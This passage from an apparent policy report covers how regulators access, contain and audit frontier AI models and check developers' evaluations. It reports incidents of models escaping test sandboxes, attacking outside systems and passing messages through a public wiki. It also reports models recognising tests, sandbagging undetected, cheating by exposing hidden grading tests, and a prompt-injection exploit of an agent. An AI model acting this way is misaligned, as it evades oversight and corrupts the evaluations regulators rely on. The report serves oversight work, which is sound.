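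| Can the agency test an unreleased model? | Yes, by consent; the reach of its legal powers is in dispute | Yes, if the developer provides it | Yes, if the developer provides it |

If a developer withdrew, CAISI or AISI could still test the public version of the model as an ordinary customer. But it would again have only the lowest level of access, and the developer's automated systems might suspend the tester's account for asking dangerous questions. Publicity would be its main remaining way to put pressure on the developer, but CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, so a developer could leave without the public learning of it.

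Neither institute needs permission to test a model that people can download. AISI's finding about DeepSeek V4-Pro, discussed earlier, came from testing such a model. Reviewers can run these models on their own computers, fine-tune them and keep their test questions secret. Access that depends on the developer's consent is therefore weakest for closed models, which include many of the most capable ones.

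Agreements have an advantage before release, when a developer can still fix problems found in testing. The EU's legal authority over unreleased models is less certain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Developers must notify the Commission of a model that will cross the threshold, which suggests that supervision can begin before release. But that duty doesn't establish that the Commission can order access at that stage, and a developer with an unreleased model would have good reason to challenge such an order in court.

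The EU has also relied on cooperation. OpenAI offered the EU access to its newest model in May 2026, when talks with Anthropic were at an early stage, according to MEXC's *Brussels opens separate AI safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a brief item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Commission had announced no access decision, so the companies had probably agreed to provide access.

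Voluntary access was therefore quicker than the formal route in the Commission's first months of enforcement. Its weakness is that the developer chooses which version to share, how much access to give and when to end it. An agency with legal powers can accept an offer and still order the developer to provide whatever it leaves out, but CAISI and AISI lack those powers and can only ask again.

### Computers, secure rooms and copies of the weights

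An agency needs its own computers if it holds the weights rather than testing through an API, which runs on the developer's computers. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. It could just fit on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size. Running it would take additional memory, so four servers with eight chips each are a more realistic minimum. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting these 32 chips for 12 weeks would cost about $130,000, compared with the $310,000 in staff costs estimated earlier for the same review.

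Fine-tuning can cost far more. A thorough attempt might use 1% as much compute as the original training run, which for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used. Cheaper attempts are still informative, since many attackers couldn't afford an expensive one either, but an agency with no computing budget can't make even those. Article 2 of the implementing regulation doesn't say whether the Commission or the developer pays for an evaluation's compute.

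Rented chips may be unsuitable for the most sensitive work, because a copy of a leading model's weights is extremely valuable. A thief who obtained one could run the model indefinitely without safeguards. The agency would need encrypted storage, strict limits on who can enter the room or copy a file, and a way to detect large data transfers. In August the Commission asked developers how they prevent this kind of theft. If it takes custody of their weights, it should protect them at least as well as it expects developers to.

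Secure rooms also protect the agency's own material. Good test questions about biological or chemical weapons may be dangerous to publish, and some may draw on classified information. Reviewers can't send those questions to a commercial API without disclosing them to the developer. CAISI's agreements address this problem by supporting classified testing. An agency without a secure room has to borrow one or use less realistic questions.

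For most reviews, the agency could leave the weights with the developer and work on the developer's machines, as Article 2 allows. This avoids creating another copy that could be stolen and saves the cost of the chips. But the developer would keep physical control, so reviewers would have to trust that it had switched off the logs and supplied the right version. A small agency should probably do this by default and keep its own hardware for downloadable models and cases where it has reason to distrust the developer.

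### Containing a model during a test

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into a target. They normally run the test in a sandbox, a closed environment with practice targets and no route to other systems. In mid-July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test left its sandbox and attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed later that month that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests, Boursorama reports.

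Both companies knew their own models and could afford good engineers. Public evaluators have had similar trouble. AISI reported in August 2026 that models had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet during its tests. Diário de Notícias also mentions evaluations that summer, by AISI and by Anthropic, in which Anthropic's models went beyond their limits. AISI may have the most experienced testing staff of any government, so a newer agency shouldn't assume it would do better.

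Containment gets harder as the number of runs grows. If a model escapes the sandbox in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, reviewers should expect about ten escapes over the 10,000 attempts in the earlier example. A sandbox that holds for a week of trials may therefore still be unsafe for a full review.

Cutting off the model's internet access completely is the simplest protection, but it can make the test results misleading. Real attackers look up documentation and download tools, so a model that can do neither may seem less capable than it is. Giving it limited access to real websites is risky. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, according to Cornelißen. Models could use any outside page they can edit in the same way.

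Testing is safer on an isolated network with imitation websites, copies of common software libraries and invented companies for the model to attack. Passwords used in the test should not work outside it. Reviewers also need to record all network traffic and store the records on equipment the model can't reach. Because tests may run for days, someone must be able to shut everything down at any hour. Building and updating such a network takes engineers away from reviews, and an agency that leaves this work out of its budget will overestimate how many models it can test.

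These precautions matter even more if the Commission has the developer's logging switched off. The developer might then not notice an escape, and the Commission would have to detect it, stop it and warn whoever was affected. A regulator whose test damaged an outside company would also have trouble persuading developers to hand over their most dangerous models, and CAISI and AISI can't compel them to.

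### The Commission's planned test environments

In September 2026 the Commission said it was developing secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment, a German trade publication relaying a report by Heise. The Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about these environments but gave no details, so their size, location and opening date remain unknown, as does whether they will be able to hold model weights.

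The AI Office had already sought outside help through a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety. According to the European Commission, one part of the call covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. A contractor could build practice networks and run tests sooner than the office could hire people to do so, but the office's engineers would still have to check the results.

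In an open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results. Test environments would help verify test results, but the Commission would also need training records or the cloud provider's logs to verify compute use.

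The facilities will be most useful if the Commission finishes them before it needs them. An access decision sets a deadline for the developer, and the Commission would waste its first weeks of access if it still had to build a network or find a secure room. It could rehearse with a downloadable model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which would require no access decision and put no company's secrets at risk. It could also plant a few escape routes in the test environment to check whether its staff notice when a model gets out.

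## Checking evaluations that the developer supplies

Most agencies, like the Commission with its written answers, begin a review with evidence the developer produced, mostly test results. They can't repeat every test, so they need to know how such results can mislead and which checks are worth the time.

### Why developers supply most of the evidence

A developer knows much more about its model than any outsider does, because it has the training data, the earlier versions and months of experience with the model inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that outside evaluators usually send requests through an interface and can't examine the model's weights or internal activity. It gives the example of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it had limited access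 to information it needed to interpret the results.

Developers do most of the testing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of this testing stays inside the companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests.

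Relying on the developer's evaluations has advantages. A developer can test a model during training and fix a weakness before release, while an agency may first see the model a few weeks before launch. The developer also pays for the computing, and its engineers already know how to get the model to perform well. Some evidence exists only inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's internal work. An agency has no comparable stock of realistic tasks. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

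Developers also publish findings that count against them. In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor and that, when researchers told it to underperform on tests, the model could do so without being detected. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left this out, so an agency can treat developers' results as serious evidence, but it still has to decide which favourable results to believe.

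### Four ways a favourable result can mislead

The developer may have chosen the wrong tests, made too little effort to draw out the model's ability, or left out unfavourable results. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently.

The choice of tests mattered when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio, another outside tester, found some improvements and some regressions. All three could be right, because they measured different things. But an agency that read only OpenAI's results would have concluded that the danger had hardly changed. Business Standard reports that an Anthropic paper that month raised a related problem with tests that use a single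 prompt. A model may refuse a direct request for something dangerous and then help after the user rewords it several times.

Weak elicitation is harder to prove, because nobody knows in advance how well a model could do. A developer that wants to release a model has little reason to work hard to make it look dangerous, and it can produce a low score without lying. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 are a disputed case. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that Anthropic put too much weight on failed experiments that a competent user would have rescued. He argues that no such user would let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. He didn't run the experiments, but reviewers with the logs could check whether he is right.

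Extra effort can reverse a finding. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for slipping malicious instructions to an AI agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combined attack worked about half the time.

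Outsiders can rarely document selective reporting, since they would need to know what results the developer left out. A missing report is easier to notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety tests, and 60 British parliamentarians complained in an open letter that August. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. The tests may well have been thorough, but the public couldn't judge them without the results.

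Evaluators now routinely find that models recognise tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model can respond to signs of a test without writing that it has noticed them, so the lower rate may not be an improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than the previous version did, although further analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use.

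Good behaviour in tests is therefore hard to interpret. METR (2026) warned in June that it could become more worried if later OpenAI models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, in a comparison by the testing company Gray Swan, iAfrica reports. OpenAI also found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The model may be more honest or better at noticing tests, and regulators can't tell which from the scores alone.

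A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. AISI tested whether models would attack software suppliers without permission in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI said the main limitation was that the models may have known they were in a simulation. A model that believed the targets were fake might attack them more readily than real ones, although AISI thought GPT-6 Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation.

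### How scoring changes a result

Even when everyone agrees on what a model did in a test, the score depends on how the evaluator counts it. METR used over 100 coding tasks to try to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

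The model often cheated. In one task it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests METR used for marking, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
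|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A small example shows why the differences are so large. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in 3 of 10, so its 50% time horizon is probably below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds in 7 of 10, and the horizon is probably above 40 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds in 3 of 6, which puts the horizon at about 40 hours.

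Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

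If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the first method and failed under the other two. An agency should therefore specify its scoring rule before it sees any results and require developers to report the number of cheating attempts as well as the final score.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the outside evaluator had to rely on the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information.

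### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of flagged models are dangerous, as in the earlier example of 3 in 30, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly fails 10% of the harmless models. Of 1,000 flagged models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 810 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being dangerous, or 2.4%.

In general, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of danger after a pass as

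p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is the share of harmless models that it wrongly fails.

| What the developer did | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested well (d = 80%) | 20 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 2.4% |
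| Elicited weakly (d = 40%) | 60 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 6.9% |
| Tested well three times and reported only a pass | About 49 of 100 | About 899 of 900 | About 5% |

The selective-reporting row assumes that errors in the three runs are independent. A dangerous model then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of failing all three, so the developer has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

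Weak elicitation nearly triples the chance that a model that passes is dangerous, but an agency would struggle to notice this from the pass rate, which rises only from 83% to 87%. The effect would be the same if half of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise catch recognised that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed.

A second test helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, only 4 dangerous and 729 harmless models pass both, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous drops to about 0.5%. If its errors are exactly the same, that chance stays at 2.4% however many times the agency repeats the test. Reviewers therefore learn more from a test with a different design than from rerunning the developer's test.

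### A developer judging its own threshold

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules with "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI wrote the definitions, chose the tests and interpreted the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber security, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol received the same ratings, except that OpenAI placed it below High for self-improvement.

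Outsiders could confirm the most about cyber security. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disclosed that a set-up error had given both Astra models more access to internal systems than it intended, so independent tests need checking too.

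These results fit OpenAI's rating but don't fully establish it. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, but AISI used a single simulated network. Another outside tester, Irregular, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

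Self-improvement is much harder to check from outside. One of OpenAI's five tests asks the model to diagnose failed experiments from OpenAI's own research, and another asks it to write faster code for an OpenAI chip. An outsider would need OpenAI's help to repeat either test. thezvi thinks the five tests are good enough only when combined with experience using the model inside the company, which outsiders also lack.

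Some of the biology tests pose the same problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen them in training, but nobody else can rerun the test unless OpenAI shares them.

A High rating commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards, so the company had a reason to avoid giving one. A striking capability can also be good publicity, but on balance GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is easier to believe than Sol's lower one. The two models also had very similar scores on OpenAI's broad capabilities index, although other tests separated them more clearly. A reviewer with time to check only one of these ratings should check Sol's.

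An outside evaluator may also confirm less than a developer claims. OpenAI said in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the High level for self-improvement. METR concluded only that the model was below Critical, which is a higher level. A model below Critical could still be dangerous enough to count as High.

### Checks in order of cost

Checking that the file is complete takes the least work, perhaps one person-week per model. For every test, an official can ask which version of the model the developer used, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the developer made and which runs it excluded. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep standard documentation for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An agency could also have developers list their planned tests before running them, so that a missing result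 would stand out.

Officials should keep each version of a document, since developers revise them. OpenAI removed a comparison chart from the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to reduce confusion. After 19 days, it corrected scores from a misconfigured health test. It recorded both changes publicly. Officials should also read the older assessments that a document refers to. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its view of the risk partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated itself. If it had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it could repeat the mistake with Opus 5.

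A complete file can still contain errors that only the developer can notice. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic had said it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions, but it had also used the public test questions. The final scores came from a separate set of questions that it hadn't trained on. A reviewer would have needed the training records to find the mistake.

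Raw logs take more work to check because someone has to read them. If the model cheated in 5% of attempts, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. At two hours per attempt, reading the sample would take about three person-weeks. The agency must choose the sample, because a developer could pick the cleanest attempts. Logs can also show weak elicitation, such as a model left idle or a broken tool that nobody fixed. They are less useful for detecting whether a model recognized a test if the model doesn't write down what it noticed.

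The next step is to rerun a sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10% of 500 dangerous tasks. The agency reruns 50 of them, chosen at random, and the model solves 12. If the true rate were 10%, a result that high would occur only about once in 300 samples, so the developer would need to explain the difference. It may have used a weaker set-up or a different version of the model, or it may have misreported the result.

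Rerunning an existing test can be cheap. AISI's median cost for a successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated network was $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000 in computing. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. But an agency that repeats the developer's test also repeats its design faults, and the model may again detect that it is being tested.

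Independent tests address this, but someone has to build them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on its simulated network and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. AISI will now have to build a harder one. It stressed that its results show the models' minimum abilities, so even a good independent test can't establish an upper limit.

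Independent testers also need the versions with reduced safeguards discussed earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a "railfree" variant, presumably one with fewer restrictions, did better on a task about evading DNA-order screening than every model SecureBio had previously tested.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how to make independent testing harder to manipulate. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, tests each new release on them and publishes every result. A public agency could adopt the same rules, though it would have to withhold details that might help an attacker.

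Whistleblowers come last because the work their reports create is the hardest to predict. A reporting channel costs little to run, but each credible report may require a full investigation at a time the agency didn't choose. Employees can supply evidence that the other checks miss, such as an instruction to stop testing once the model had passed. The people with the best evidence usually have the most to lose by sharing it, so the legal protections described earlier are important here.

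### When a penalty deters misreporting

These checks also discourage false reports, provided that the expected penalty exceeds what a developer could gain by lying:

audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from misreporting.

Suppose an agency audits one model in ten, an audit detects a false report half the time, and the fine is $1.2 billion. The expected penalty for a false report is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1.2 billion = $60 million, so the fine deters a developer from filing one only if the developer would gain less than that amount.

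A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns the expected penalty of $60 million in about 13 hours. If misreporting let it release a model a month early and raised that month's revenue by 5%, it would gain about $167 million. Better auditors alone couldn't remove this incentive, because the expected penalty would be only $120 million even if every audit detected every false report. With detection still at 50%, the agency would have to audit at least 12 of 40 models a year instead of 4.

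Whistleblowers can help at much lower cost. If there is also a 5% chance that an employee exposes the false report, independently of any audit, the total chance of discovery rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the expected penalty almost doubles, to $117 million.

The condition assumes that the company cares only about money, and it leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which could be larger than the fine. It also applies only to deliberate misreporting, since a fine won't stop engineers from misconfiguring a test by accident. Even when a developer deliberately makes a weak attempt to draw out a model's capabilities, an agency would find the intent hard to prove. Precise reporting duties make lies easier to prove, because a specific claim such as "we made 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks and excluded none" is either true or false, while a vague one such as "we tested the model thoroughly"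 is almost impossible to disprove.

### The case for verifying declarations

The AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament supported the November 2026 open letter that asked the EU to verify developers' declarations. According to Uuk, the letter cites models with dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems that attacked European computers that year. It asks the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

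The letter's case doesn't depend on developers being dishonest. Honest companies also make mistakes, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's corrections to their system cards illustrate.

Developers will still have to run most of the tests, because no agency has the staff to run them itself. An agency can realistically aim to check every file and a sample of logs, and to save independent tests for favourable claims that would be dangerous if wrong. If the file takes one person-week and the logs take three, the basic checks take 0.8 team-weeks per model, or 32 team-weeks for 40 models. That is about 8% of the illustrative agency's capacity, and the time per model fits within the one team-week that the earlier scheme allowed for each model in the paperwork tier.

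## Handing reviews to private or independent evaluators

Most agencies lack the skills and equipment to run independent tests, but outside organisations such as METR, Irregular and SecureBio have them. An agency can commission tests from these organisations, or a legislature can require developers to hire them. How far a regulator can trust the results depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, who tells it what to examine and who decides what happens to the model afterwards.

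### Four ways to use outside evaluators

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sets the task? | Who takes the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts appointed by the agency | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Licensed bodies hired by developers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, within government rules | The licensed body, if its certificate has legal force; otherwise the agency or a court |
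| Mandatory annual auditors | Usually the developer | The developer | The statute | The enforcement authority and the courts |
| Evaluators embedded in a company | The company or the agency | The company or the agency | Whoever appointed them | The company, unless the law gives the decision to someone else |

An evaluator hired by the developer may lose its next contract to a more lenient competitor if it reports bad news, a risk that an expert working for the agency doesn't face. Compulsory audits guarantee auditors some work but don't remove this risk, because the developer can still change auditors.

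Embedded evaluators spend months inside a company, so they can follow decisions and internal tests that a visitor would miss, but they may also come to share the company's outlook. Partly for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits each posting to seven years for the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants. An AI developer that invites evaluators in can end the invitation at any time. It may also control what they publish, as OpenAI could with any of METR's conclusions that depended on confidential information. A statute could prevent both by letting the agency choose the evaluators and giving them the right to report to the agency without the company's approval.

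### Experts appointed by the European Commission

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how the Commission selects these experts, and the regulation also governs access to models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

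Experts must be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under review. Under Article 3, the European Commission has to consider three things when it judges this:

- whether the expert shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a developer;
- whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before;
- whether the expert has had contracts with the developer under review, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months.

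None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Suppose an evaluator finished a paid test for one developer in March, and the Commission wants it to examine a competitor's model in November. The Commission must take the contract into account but can still appoint the evaluator. If the contract had ended 14 months before the appointment, the Commission could also take it into account, because 12 months is only the minimum look-back period.

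An outright ban would be simpler, but it would probably exclude most qualified evaluators, because even unpaid testers usually have to sign a contract to get access to an unreleased model. If the Commission instead judges case by case, it will be tempted to overlook conflicts when it can't find anyone else. Publishing its reasons for each appointment would make conflicts harder to overlook.

Article 3 also restricts experts' past ties to developers more than their future ones. Experts must stay independent throughout their appointment, but the article doesn't forbid them to take a job with the developer immediately afterwards. An expert who hopes for such a job has a reason to review the developer's model leniently. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce this temptation, though it might also discourage good candidates.

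Developers can object to an expert in writing but can't veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. It may also end one if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The high standard of proof stops a developer from getting a strict evaluator removed with vague complaints. But Article 3 sets no deadline for objections, so a developer could raise one halfway through the tests.

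Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can invite applications and keep a standing list, from which it can choose without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the service under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. A standing list would be most useful in an urgent case, if the Commission had already checked the candidates' contracts and security. In each case, the expert only carries out the evaluation, and the Commission decides what to do about the findings.

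### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the state has no system for approving auditors. California is building two such systems under SB 813 and AB 1405, which its governor signed on 9 September, but it doesn't require any developer to use them.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
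|---|---|---|---|
| What does the evaluator examine? | Whether the developer has kept to its safety framework and met related disclosure duties | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
| Who approves the evaluator? | Nobody, but it must meet conditions in the statute | The Government Operations Agency, through designation | The same agency, through registration |
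| Must a developer hire one? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| What legal effect does a favourable report have? | The audit provisions give it none | A court may consider the audit but isn't bound by it | The act gives it none |
| When do the duties start? | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later | The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

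The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Under the Act, the auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which covers the framework, reports at release, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in Section 15. Law firms' summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

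As under SB 53, the developer writes the framework. Suppose the framework promises 20 attempts at each of 100 dangerous tasks. The auditor can confirm that the company made all 2,000 attempts, but Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to assess whether those were the right 100 tasks. The audit is still useful because it gives an outsider access to all the material reasonably necessary to check claims that the public has to take on trust.

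Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. It can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking copies, which protects secrets but slows the audit and makes it harder for anyone else to check.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, after redacting trade secrets and security details, and send the state the redacted copy. Officials can ask to see the report, but the Act allows redactions in that copy too. Another provision exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. An Attorney General who wants to check a suspicious audit will need the unredacted version.

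Illinois's fines for skipping the audit are small for the companies the law covers. According to Levi and colleagues, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that the audit's findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which may matter more than the fines.

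The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications, tests and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free from the client's control. The organizations may accept the market rate from the company they assess, but not a fee that depends on the result.

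The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and developers have less incentive to take part than they would have had under earlier versions of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which includes those versions, shows that certification would originally have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm from its model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The final law makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Weakening the protection was sensible, since strong protection would have made a lenient evaluator even more valuable to a careless developer. But developers now have little reason to hire a designated body unless customers, insurers or another law demand it.

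AB 1405 is closer to a public register than to a licence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California must register. Applicants must describe their services, standards and methods, but they don't have to pass a competence test. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and can adopt further professional standards.

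Registered auditors can't audit their own earlier work or assign someone to audit a subject that person was responsible for at the client in the previous 12 months. They also can't look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the act would have banned them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the final version dropped this. Auditors must state in their reports what they didn't examine and where they lacked access. This is one of the act's best provisions, because a regulator can do much more with a favourable report that lists its gaps than with one that doesn't.

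California also narrowed what counts as a covered audit. A version of SB 813 described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee included audits of AI models, but both final laws cover only audits of internal controls, processes or systems. A company that only measures a model's hacking ability may therefore not need to register under AB 1405.

The dates don't fit together well either. Illinois's first audits will start a year before California's register opens, and perhaps before California has designated anyone. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois's schedule gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise it needs. The federal government may eventually combine the two states' approaches. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft under which the federal government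 would license verification organisations and require large developers to retain them. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission environmental audits every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year test of a different system.

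The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in the new system and left the others in the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose its own.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
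3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if these repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

Repeat measurements in both groups showed how corrupt the old system was. Its auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

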